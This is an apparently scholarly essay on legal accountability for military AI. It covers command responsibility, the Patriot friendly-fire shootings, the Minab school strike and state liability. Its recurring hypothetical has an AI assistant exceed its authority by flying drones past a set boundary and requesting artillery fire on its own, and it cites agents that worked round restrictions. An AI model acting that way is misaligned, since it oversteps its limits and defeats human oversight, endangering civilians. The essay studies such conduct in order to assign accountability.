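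The river log is weaker evidence than a bombed school. It put the commander on notice that the assistant ignored boundaries, but much less clearly that it might have people killed. If the log had recorded a fire request that the sergeant caught and cancelled, the commander would have known of the danger that later killed the civilians. Near misses are therefore legally important, and a log that filed both the river incident and a cancelled fire request under "minor deviation" would hide the difference.

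Notice can make the people around the assistant guilty, but it doesn't make the assistant a subordinate either. A sergeant who knew about the cancelled request and let the assistant keep its link might be reckless. If that amounted to a war crime, the company commander could be liable for failing to prevent the sergeant's crime, and might also be reckless personally. Both routes are easier under customary law than at the ICC, where awareness of a risk is not enough for most war crimes.

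Suppose the logs of many such assistants record one unauthorised fire request in every 50 patrols. For a company commander, the risk on the next patrol is 2%, far below virtual certainty. For a general whose units send out 200 patrols, the chance of at least one such request is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, if the patrols are independent. The chance of civilian deaths is lower, because most of these requests might kill nobody. Still, the general is much closer to certainty than the company commander, although neither knows which patrol it will be. Courts have yet to decide whether near-certainty about a whole fleet counts as knowledge for a single strike.

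If liability begins with notice, commanders have a reason not to read logs. Under the Medina instruction, which required actual knowledge, they could avoid liability this way. Article 28 handles this better because a commander can be at fault for failing to make inquiries. That would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where 54 days passed before the security team found the Medicare breach.

The company may also get a new commander between the deviation and the strike. International courts have refused to hold commanders liable for crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took over. Buchan and Tsagourias think a successor should still have to deal with a weapon's past crimes and at least reassess the weapon before using it again. Whether or not courts accept that view, a successor who has read the log has notice of the deviation on every later patrol, so an army should hand over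 an agent's record along with the agent.

### The dispute over the responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that fully autonomous weapons leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. He thought it unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not predict if they had warned of the weapon's limits, or to blame a commander whose orders did not determine whom it attacked. Nor could the machine be held responsible, because nothing would count as punishing it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Human Rights Watch took a similar view in 2015 and, as the Future of Life Institute recounts, called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons because it saw no plausible way to close this accountability gap.

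Sparrow is most persuasive about the sergeant, who gave a clear order, and less so about the company commander. A person who knowingly gives an unpredictable system access to artillery can deserve blame for that choice, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular deaths. But blame for taking a risk is less serious than blame for killing civilians, and much of the disagreement is about whether the lesser blame is enough.

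Heller replies that people who object to the gap must show that it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Nobody is guilty of a war crime when an unexpected wind blows a bomb onto houses, or when a soldier shoots a child after honestly mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes than people, there might be fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

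Critics also say that so many people are involved in an autonomous weapon that each can blame someone else. Heller thinks they overstate this, because the system will usually contain traces of who ordered or programmed what. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Orić case that prosecutors need not identify the individual culprit, as long as the culprit belonged to a group under the accused commander's control. That ruling helps less at the river, where the patrol, the battery and the manufacturer may answer to three different superiors, so prosecutors would at least have to show which group the culprit came from.

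Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that an existing accountability gap is no reason to accept another. She adds that calling a death a mistake can conceal a faulty system for choosing targets. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because soldiers and AI increasingly choose targets together. Her examples include Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. According to press reports, staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If the target was wrong, assigning the error to the person or the software alone would make little sense.

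When Bo wrote, she knew of no prosecution over a war crime involving AI targeting, so she looked to aviation for an idea of what courts might do. As automation took over more of the flying, investigators kept blaming the pilots, who were closest to the accidents. The sergeant is closest to the assistant and could easily be blamed in the same way.

Heller's comparison with human soldiers works well for honest mistakes. A human scout who mistook the people in the vehicle for soldiers would go unpunished, just as the assistant would. But suppose the assistant's written reasoning showed that it had recognised them as civilians and requested fire anyway. OpenAI's agents did something similar but milder when they raised the question of permission and then carried on. A human scout who knowingly requested fire on civilians would be a murderer, and the scout's commander might be liable too. If the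 assistant did it, perhaps nobody would be liable. Heller could answer that the right comparison is a missile with a faulty guidance system, which also commits no crime. That answer is convincing for a malfunction, but much less convincing for an agent that understood the limit and worked round it. Misalignment may therefore produce a gap that does not already exist in the law of human accidents.

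### Extending the doctrine to machines

States could close part of this gap by amending the Rome Statute or writing a new treaty. They could also change their army manuals and military penal codes, which might alter customary law over time. Spadaro discusses all these routes and doubts that any is necessary or useful. She argues that if the law made commanders liable for a machine's acts when no human has committed a crime, anyone nominally in control could become guilty through negligence, contrary to the principle that nobody should be punished without personal guilt. She would rather ensure that some human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible.

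Her objection is strong against automatic liability but weaker against a rule that punishes only careless supervision, because Article 28 already makes commanders liable if they negligently fail to learn of their soldiers' crimes. Still, a commander shares the blame for a crime with the soldiers who committed it, but might carry all of the blame if an agent did the same thing.

Another proposal, which Jenks attributes to the law professor Geoff Corn, would move some of that burden to earlier decisions. Corn calls it procurement or acquisition accountability. Testers and evaluators would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a system might, for instance, mistake a school for a command post, and failed to reduce the risk when they could have. In the river case, this would cover whoever tested the artillery link and overlooked that the assistant could write requests itself.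 Spadaro points to obstacles to charging developers with war crimes, and these apply to testers too. Their work may take place in peacetime, years before the strike, and prosecutors would have to connect it to both the armed conflict and the deaths. Severe penalties might also lead testers to write lists of warnings too long for any sergeant to use.

Miller would leave the criminal doctrine as it is and change the weapons. Under this proposal, a state could lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if its design let commanders understand its capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and area of its operation, and investigate unexpected actions. The river assistant might fail the area requirement, since it flew drones across a boundary that the sergeant had set in words. Software that stopped the drones from crossing would meet that requirement, and a court could examine a commander's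 decision to switch it off.

Bo expects courts to move towards punishing omissions and known risks. National legislatures could do the same more openly by making it an offence to keep an agent in service after a serious warning without taking reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to show that the software was a subordinate or had criminal intent. Lawmakers would still have to define a serious warning. If every stray drone counted as one, a careful commander might stop using agents or, worse, ask for logs that record less.

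## Who answered for wrong targets: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

Even where no court could convict anyone, an army can hold its own commanders to account. *International Law Studies*, the journal of the US Naval War College, has published the argument that AI weapons therefore leave no accountability gap. On this view, a commander answers personally for every means of warfare the command uses, including software, and superiors can enforce this through military discipline. This is correct as a statement of a commander's duty, and NDTV reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine contains much the same rule, but it is less reliable as a prediction of whether commanders will be held to account. American forces relying on automated systems hit the wrong targets in 2003 and again in 2026, and apparently no commander has publicly lost a post over either case.

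### How superiors act without a crime

After a serious incident, a senior officer appoints someone, usually from outside the unit, to investigate. The investigator collects logs and sworn statements and decides what most probably happened, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies. The senior officer can then accept or reject the findings.

Superiors can then relieve a commander (remove him or her from the post) simply because they have lost confidence in that person. They can also issue a written reprimand, which often ends an officer's chances of promotion if it goes into the permanent file. If the evidence points to an offence, they can send the case to a court-martial. Relief and reprimand do not require a crime, so they avoid the main obstacle to applying command responsibility to software.

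The US Navy applies this kind of accountability strictly. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) describes the collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald with a merchant ship near Japan in June 2017, which killed seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed. The officer in charge of the bridge failed to give way and, against Navy procedures, did not call him. The Navy still relieved the captain of command and charged him, though it later dropped the charges for unrelated reasons.

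Pyle, a Navy lawyer, then imagines a captain on trial in 2026 for a collision that happened because an autonomous navigation system misidentified a ship and never alerted her. Pyle thinks the captain should still answer for it. If the Navy holds captains responsible for young officers who may break the rules, it would be odd to be more lenient about a machine that follows its programming.

This argument works for a system that applies fixed rules. It is much weaker for an agent built on a language model, which may be less predictable than a young officer the captain has trained for months. But Pyle also argues that commanders who must answer for machines will limit the ones whose behaviour they can't foresee, which applies to agents too. At the river, a company commander who expected to be relieved over any stray fire request would probably have asked more questions about the artillery link.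 The deterrent depends on commanders believing that their superiors will relieve them.

### What the Patriot crews saw

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review explains, displays the results to the crew as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio signal, and a friendly plane's transponder should reply automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

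On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

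The silence was weak evidence of an enemy missile, because a friendly plane with a broken transponder would not answer either. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment, which seemed to its crew to be working normally. Neither the crew nor the people on the ground knew that the plane could not answer.

According to FlightGlobal, the battery was also in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. This meant that it was operating separately from other units, without the full picture of the airspace they could have supplied, but its crew still decided to fire.

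Eleven days later, on 2 April, another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his plane as a ballistic missile. By later accounts, the crew was ordered to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic firing mode, and the system fired without anyone separately deciding to shoot at that target. If so, this crew had less control than the crew that chose to fire on the Tornado. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar (Fox News).

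Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign. Adding the two friendly planes makes eleven engagements, so 18% were against friendly planes, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

A computer that rarely misreads a friendly plane can still produce such a rate. The coalition flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If the system had misread only one friendly sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly half the missile symbols crews saw would have been friendly planes. The error rate in this example is invented, and crews did not act on every alarm.

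### What the inquiries found, and who paid

The British inquiry's results reached Parliament in May 2004. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin (2004), said the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules. He listed contributory factors including the failed IFF, rules of engagement that did not protect friendly planes well enough, and very broad criteria for what counted as an anti-radiation missile. FlightGlobal adds firing doctrine and training. The American investigation also found that the crew had followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

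An Army briefing had already described the weakness in training. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole. According to SpaceNews, its main conclusion was that the machines had too much autonomy and their operators had too small a role in choosing targets. The board also found that the systems for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that Patriot could not combine its radar data with that of other sensors.

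The board's most damaging remark was about the people who ran the programme. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. Somebody senior had therefore known, or should have known, about the danger for years.

Even so, there seems to be no public record of anyone being relieved of command, reprimanded or tried over either shooting. For the crew that shot down the Tornado, this looks fair. They believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to fire in that situation. But clearing them should have shifted scrutiny to whoever had set the criteria, written the rules and put a battery into action without its full communications. Different offices made those decisions over many years, so no single commander was an obvious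 choice for removal.

Shooting down the F/A-18 is harder to excuse because, after the Tornado, commanders knew that Patriot could mistake a friendly plane for a missile. They could not have switched the batteries off, because Iraq was firing missiles at their troops. They could have required a person to decide on every launch, though this would have slowed reactions to real attacks. It is debatable whether eleven days was enough time to weigh that trade-off and train crews on it, but military accountability exists to examine such questions.

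The battery officer at the river is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The fire request looked genuine, and the officer presumably followed the battery's procedures. If the Army treated this case as it treated the Tornado, it would clear the battery officer. It might also clear the company commander if approving the artillery link had broken no rule. The Army would then have investigated thoroughly without holding anyone accountable.

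### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine indicates and to stop looking for evidence against it. It leads people to act on wrong outputs or to miss problems because the machine did not flag them.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong output. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, which makes sense if the enemy is firing many missiles and there is no time for doubt. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), has long warned that its crews trusted the automation too readily. Telling crews to be sceptical doesn't solve this, because a crew that doubts a correct warning may die, and one minute is too short to find out which warnings are correct. Crews need an independent source of information, which the crew that fired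 on the Tornado lacked because of its communications problem.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were in class. The death toll is disputed, but in all of the counts most of the dead were children. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists at least 157 dead, and Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died.

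The cause of the error is clearer. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A preliminary military investigation found that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (The New York Times, 2026).

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports the findings of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. Commercial satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 some American analysts noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

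NDTV also cites a report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. This doesn't fit well with the other details, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been older than that, or they may have shown the buildings and nobody recognised a school.

A more important conflict concerns warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software repeatedly alerted users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected the AI to identify outdated intelligence for them. Both accounts could be true of different people or different software, but different people would be at fault in each.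 If the alerts appeared, whoever chose to skip them should be fairly easy to identify. If staff merely assumed that no alert meant the data was good, the fault is shared by everyone who made that assumption and whoever allowed it to become common.

### How much AI had to do with it

The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and approve strikes. According to NDTV, the school was entered into Maven with its wrong label, along with other possible targets, and Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day.

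Accounts of the AI's role differ. Officials cited by Bloomberg described over-reliance on it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead emphasizes human fault, and adds that human reviewers with only old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. In October, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited Bloomberg's reporting when she called on the Pentagon to release its findings. In November, she said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the war at all, but that she needed to know for a fact (Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*).

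Bloomberg and Semafor disagree less than their headlines suggest. The false label was in the database before any AI used it, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no available reporting shows that an AI decided by itself to attack a school. It is still unclear whether people checked less because Maven was there. If they did, that would be automation bias of the second kind, in which nobody checks because the system has not flagged a problem.

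Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts largely agreed, but said that users of such tools often come to rely on them for things the contract does not promise. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that the Pentagon had ever asked for one.

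Other decisions probably mattered at least as much as the software. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to check targets. The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Senator Mark Kelly raised this cut with Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, in a hearing (Senator Kelly's office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the school, and no rule required such a review.

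A rough calculation shows the effect of the cut. If a specialist needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, which is two or three working days for ten people or about four weeks for one. The ten minutes are a guess, but these were planned targets in a war the United States started, so it could have waited the extra days.

### An investigation that nobody has published

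An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. Publicly, President Trump first suggested that Iran had done it, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

Admiral Cooper ordered the investigation, although his command had carried out the strike. Pentagon officials reportedly made it a formal inquiry, which can recommend anything from a reprimand to a court-martial, and put an outside general in charge to give it some distance from the command (Jowhar's *Pentagon intensifies investigation of recent Iran school strike*). The Naval War College argument relies on this process of military investigation and discipline.

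The inquiry had published no findings by early December. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold the findings until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the findings. Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News told WBOI that Washington had announced no compensation for the families.

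Nine months is not unusually long, since the British summary on the Tornado took almost fourteen. But the Tornado's investigators published when they had finished. The victims also came from an allied country, whose air force ran its own inquiry and whose minister had to explain the result to Parliament, while Iran has no comparable leverage over the Pentagon.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). NDTV quotes the mission as saying that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's findings are not binding, and a prosecutor would still have to establish an individual's state of mind, which is difficult under the Rome Statute.

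Superiors could relieve an officer immediately for failing to check a target, without that proof. But they could relieve only people below them, and some of the decisions that mattered came from above. Cooper did not decide how many civilian-harm specialists the department would employ or whether to start the war. Civilian leaders answer to Congress and voters, who can judge them on Minab only if they know what happened, so holding the findings until after an election weakens that accountability.

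This silence seems to come from the Army's wider reluctance to find fault with commanders rather than from AI, though AI gives the Army one more thing to blame. On 1 March, the day after Minab, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Commanders could not blame an algorithm for these deaths, and soldiers had warned that the port was poorly defended. Yet an Army review concluded that commanders had made "every effort" to protect the soldiers, and its readable parts recommend no discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

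### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The Minab strike supports this warning because people approved it, but their approval added little since it rested on the same wrong database entry.

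The hearing could do little to establish the facts, because none of the witnesses spoke for the Pentagon or Palantir. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from two human rights groups, two policy institutes and a university. A request by Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons may achieve more. They asked for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate the reported AI failures, with unrestricted access (Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). An inspector general could check the logs to see whether the alerts that CNN described ever appeared.

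### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a pattern she saw in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its builders. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, lost control. Much of the public criticism fell on them.

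The Patriot cases fit half of this description. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little control, since they had only a symbol, an unanswered signal and about a minute to decide. But the inquiries faulted the criteria, the rules and the training instead of the crew, whom they treated as having done what the Army taught them. Elish's concern is that blame falls on the wrong person, whereas after the Patriot shootings it was spread so widely that apparently no one lost a job.

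It is not yet clear who will be held accountable for Minab. If the Pentagon blames only the officer who entered the coordinates, Elish's term "moral crumple zone" will partly fit, because that officer would be carrying the blame for a neglected database, a rushed schedule and a dismissed safety team. It would not fit fully, because targeting staff had far more than a minute and could have asked for a recent picture. The statement that humans and not AI were to blame is incomplete until someone identifies the people responsible.

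Blame can also move in the opposite direction, from people to software. Officials may find it convenient if the public believes that "the AI" (Maven) chose the school, because they would not have to reprimand anyone and the people who set the pace of the campaign would escape attention. Critics of military AI could unintentionally contribute to this by focusing mainly on the software.

At the river, the sergeant is the most likely moral crumple zone. A hurried investigator could write that the sergeant "failed to monitor the system" and close the case. The company commander fits the term much less well because the commander had weeks to find out what the link allowed.

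### Machines without goals of their own

Neither Patriot nor Maven had goals of its own. Patriot's computer compared the Tornado's flight path with stored criteria and displayed the symbol that matched. Maven sorted and presented data, including a false label that people had failed to correct. Neither system was misaligned or acted beyond its orders, so both cases are easier than the one at the river. They are useful mainly because accountability was still so weak.

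Investigators could trace the Tornado's misclassification to the criteria in the Patriot's computer, and the school's label to a database record and a note from 2019. With an AI agent, they may be unable to tell whether it misread an order, was tampered with or was misaligned. A superior who didn't want to relieve anyone could then say for years, sincerely, that the cause was not yet known. An army can avoid this by deciding in advance that a commander answers for certain choices, such as giving an agent access to artillery, whatever caused the agent's behaviour.

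If CNN's sources are right, an officer in the Minab case saw a warning that the intelligence was old and went on without checking, and investigators can look for that officer. An AI agent told to complete the target list by a deadline might clear such warnings to finish the job, much as OpenAI's agents worked around the blocks on government websites. The list would then reach the commander with no open warnings, and no officer would have decided to ignore the ones the agent cleared.

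## What the state and the manufacturer owe when an agent exceeds its authority

A state can owe reparation for a strike even if none of its soldiers committed a crime or was removed from a post. Claimants must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The river strike was almost certainly the state's conduct, because states have long been responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders. Whether it broke an obligation is less clear, and if it was a blameless accident, the families of the dead may have no claim against the state. A claim against the company that built the assistant may be stronger than it first appears, at least in American courts.

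### Soldiers who exceeded their orders

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as an act of the state. An organ is any person or entity that has this status under the state's own law, including a parliament or an individual soldier. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct still counts as the state's when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it acts "in that capacity", meaning as an organ and not as a private individual. Without this rule, a state could escape responsibility for its soldiers' misconduct by showing that its orders forbade it.

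The rule is much older than the Articles. In December 1914, two Mexican officers demanded gold from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When he didn't pay, they took him to a barracks and later had him shot. Nobody had authorised the officers to extort money, but a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because they had presented themselves as officers and used the powers of their rank. The award described such officials as acting "under cover of their status", according to a United Nations record of a later debate. Mexico would have escaped responsibility only if the killing had been unconnected to the officers' official role.

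Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also sets out commanders' duties, contains a specific rule for war. A state that violates the protocol or the Geneva Conventions must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. This may go further than Article 7, since "all acts" could include what soldiers do privately. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but a 1907 Hague Convention contains nearly the same rule.

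The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, applied the rule to a whole army in 2005. Ugandan troops had fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 and occupied the district of Ituri. They killed and tortured civilians, destroyed villages and looted gold and diamonds. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the ICJ held that all this was Uganda's conduct, whether or not the soldiers had disobeyed instructions or exceeded their authority. That included the looting, even though the court had no convincing proof that looting was government policy. The court also found that Uganda had failed in its duty to be vigilant about its troops' actions.

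Much later, in 2022, the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments, the last due in September 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

### The assistant as equipment, then as an organ

Suppose first that the river assistant is equipment, like a rifle or a radio. Equipment has no conduct of its own in law, so a court would look at the people who used it. The battery officer ordered the guns to fire, and the company commander approved the artillery link. Both are organs of the state, and neither disobeyed an order, so the strike is the state's act under Article 4 alone.

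It could also be argued that the assistant is itself something like an organ of the state. This stretches Article 4, because "entity" normally means a public body such as a ministry, and no army seems to have given software that status. But if a court accepted the argument, the fire request would be the state's act too, and under Article 7 the state couldn't use the sergeant's limit as a defence. The assistant used a link that the army had given it and wrote in the patrol's name, much as Caire's killers used their rank. The exception for private acts can cover a soldier who robs a shop while on leave, but it is hard to imagine how it would apply to the assistant, which has no private capacity in which to act.

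The state is therefore responsible for the strike on either view, and *War Torts* reaches the same conclusion about autonomous weapons generally. The assistant's reason for asking for fire also matters less. Buchan and Tsagourias would excuse a commander whose weapon had gone rogue, but a state has no such excuse when its own officer fires its guns.

The two views lead to different results when no human acts after the assistant does. Suppose the drone had crashed into a house on the far bank and hurt someone. If the assistant is equipment, the state's relevant conduct is the earlier decision to issue it, and claimants would have to find a fault in that decision. If the assistant is an organ of the state, the flight itself is the state's conduct. Tampering is harder to judge on either view. If an enemy takes over a drone and flies it into a house, the enemy has arguably committed the act,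 and the army would then be answerable only for failing to secure the drone.

### Whether an honest mistake breaks the laws of war

Three of the protocol's rules matter most in the river case. An army may not direct attacks at civilians. It may not attack if it expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. On a common reading, all three rules depend on what the attackers knew or could have found out, so attackers who make a reasonable mistake break none of them.

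The battery officer's mistake about the target may well have been reasonable, so a claim would be stronger if it relied on the duty to verify. The sergeant was reachable the whole time, and a short radio call would have exposed the false request. The company commander could have asked what the link allowed, and the procurement office could have tested it.

A claimant could rely on all these omissions together. A criminal court has to match each failure with a guilty person, and a superior has to decide whom to relieve, but the state is a single party and answers for all its offices. This helps the claimant when many people each made a small mistake. At Minab, each officer involved in the strike might have been unaware of the changes that analysts had noted in 2019, although the state, in a sense, had the information. The law is unsettled on how far a court would combine knowledge this way.

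Whether the assistant is an organ of the state could matter here. Suppose its records show that it classified the people in the vehicle as civilians and requested fire anyway. If the assistant is equipment, that classification is data that no soldier had read, but if it is an organ, a claimant could argue that the state knowingly attacked civilians, which is a much graver breach than failing to verify a target. A court would first have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense, which Spadaro would dispute.

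The state may also have committed no breach. If the army had required the sergeant to confirm every request and had tested the assistant in thousands of exercises, but the assistant still got round the check in a way no expert had foreseen, the army would probably have taken every feasible precaution. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, criticises the law of war for providing no remedy in such cases. The responsibility gap in criminal law would then also exist in the law governing states.

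This defence should become harder to use over time. After the incidents that OpenAI and others disclosed in 2026, an army can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent working round a restriction. It could still argue that it had not foreseen the particular route. That argument's success probably depends on whether the army had limited what the assistant could do by any route, for instance by ensuring that the link could not carry a fire request.

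Proof may be a bigger obstacle than the rules. The army holds the logs and perhaps a copy of the model, while the claimant has only physical damage as evidence. The 2022 Uganda judgment helps somewhat. According to Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability*, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof, but the court can shift it to the party better able to establish a fact. In occupied territory, most of the burden falls on the occupier. Four of the judges criticised the ruling's flexible rules as unclear or inconsistent, and one described the court's method of setting the sums as "snatched from thin air".

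Only the families' government can bring such a case, and the ICJ can't hear it unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in advance, and the United States was not one of them.

### What the families could receive under US law

If the patrol was American, the families could look to US law instead, but two statutes exclude claims arising from combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. The Foreign Claims Act, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets military commissions pay foreigners up to $100,000 for a death, an injury or damaged property, and the Treasury can pay more in deserving cases. But it rules out claims that result "directly or indirectly" from an act of US forces in combat. People from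 an enemy country must also satisfy a commission or the local commander that they are friendly to the United States.

The combat exclusion has a narrow exception for an accident or malfunction of a military aircraft on its way to or from a combat mission. If the drone at the river had malfunctioned on its way back and fallen through a farmer's roof, the farmer might be able to claim for the roof, even though the families of the people killed by the shells could not claim for their deaths.

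The military can also make *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and not an admission of legal fault. A 2019 law allowed up to $3 million a year for them, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation, and Congress later extended the authorization for a decade. Just Security reports that the Pentagon made no such payments in 2020 and one in 2021.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025. For each strike, it states that a payment was not appropriate but gives no reason. Even if the department had spent its whole annual allowance on payments for the deaths, each family would have received about $19,600. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of the programme to prevent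 and respond to civilian harm, possibly in breach of federal law (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

### Crootof's war torts

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be strictly liable in tort for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Under strict liability, the state pays even if it was careful. Crootof argues that it will be nearly impossible to prove who was careless with a complicated and unpredictable machine. She also compares such weapons to dangerous animals, whose owners often have to pay for the harm the animals do even if the owners weren't at fault. A negligence rule, under which a state pays only if it was careless, encourages the state to use a weapon carefully, but strict liability also encourages it to use the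 weapon less often.

States may find it easier to pay compensation if doing so does not label them as criminals. *War Torts* describes the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 after its Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. All 290 people on board died. The United States offered the families compensation soon afterwards and settled Iran's case for $61.8 million in 1996, but it never admitted fault, and the Navy did not publicly punish anyone.

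The 2016 proposal might not cover the river case because it concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves, whereas the assistant only requested fire and a human officer ordered it. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict from both lawful and unlawful acts. A state would then have to pay whether the mistake came from a scout, a missile or an assistant. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) proposes a standing international scheme to replace the separate commissions that states now set up after particular crises.

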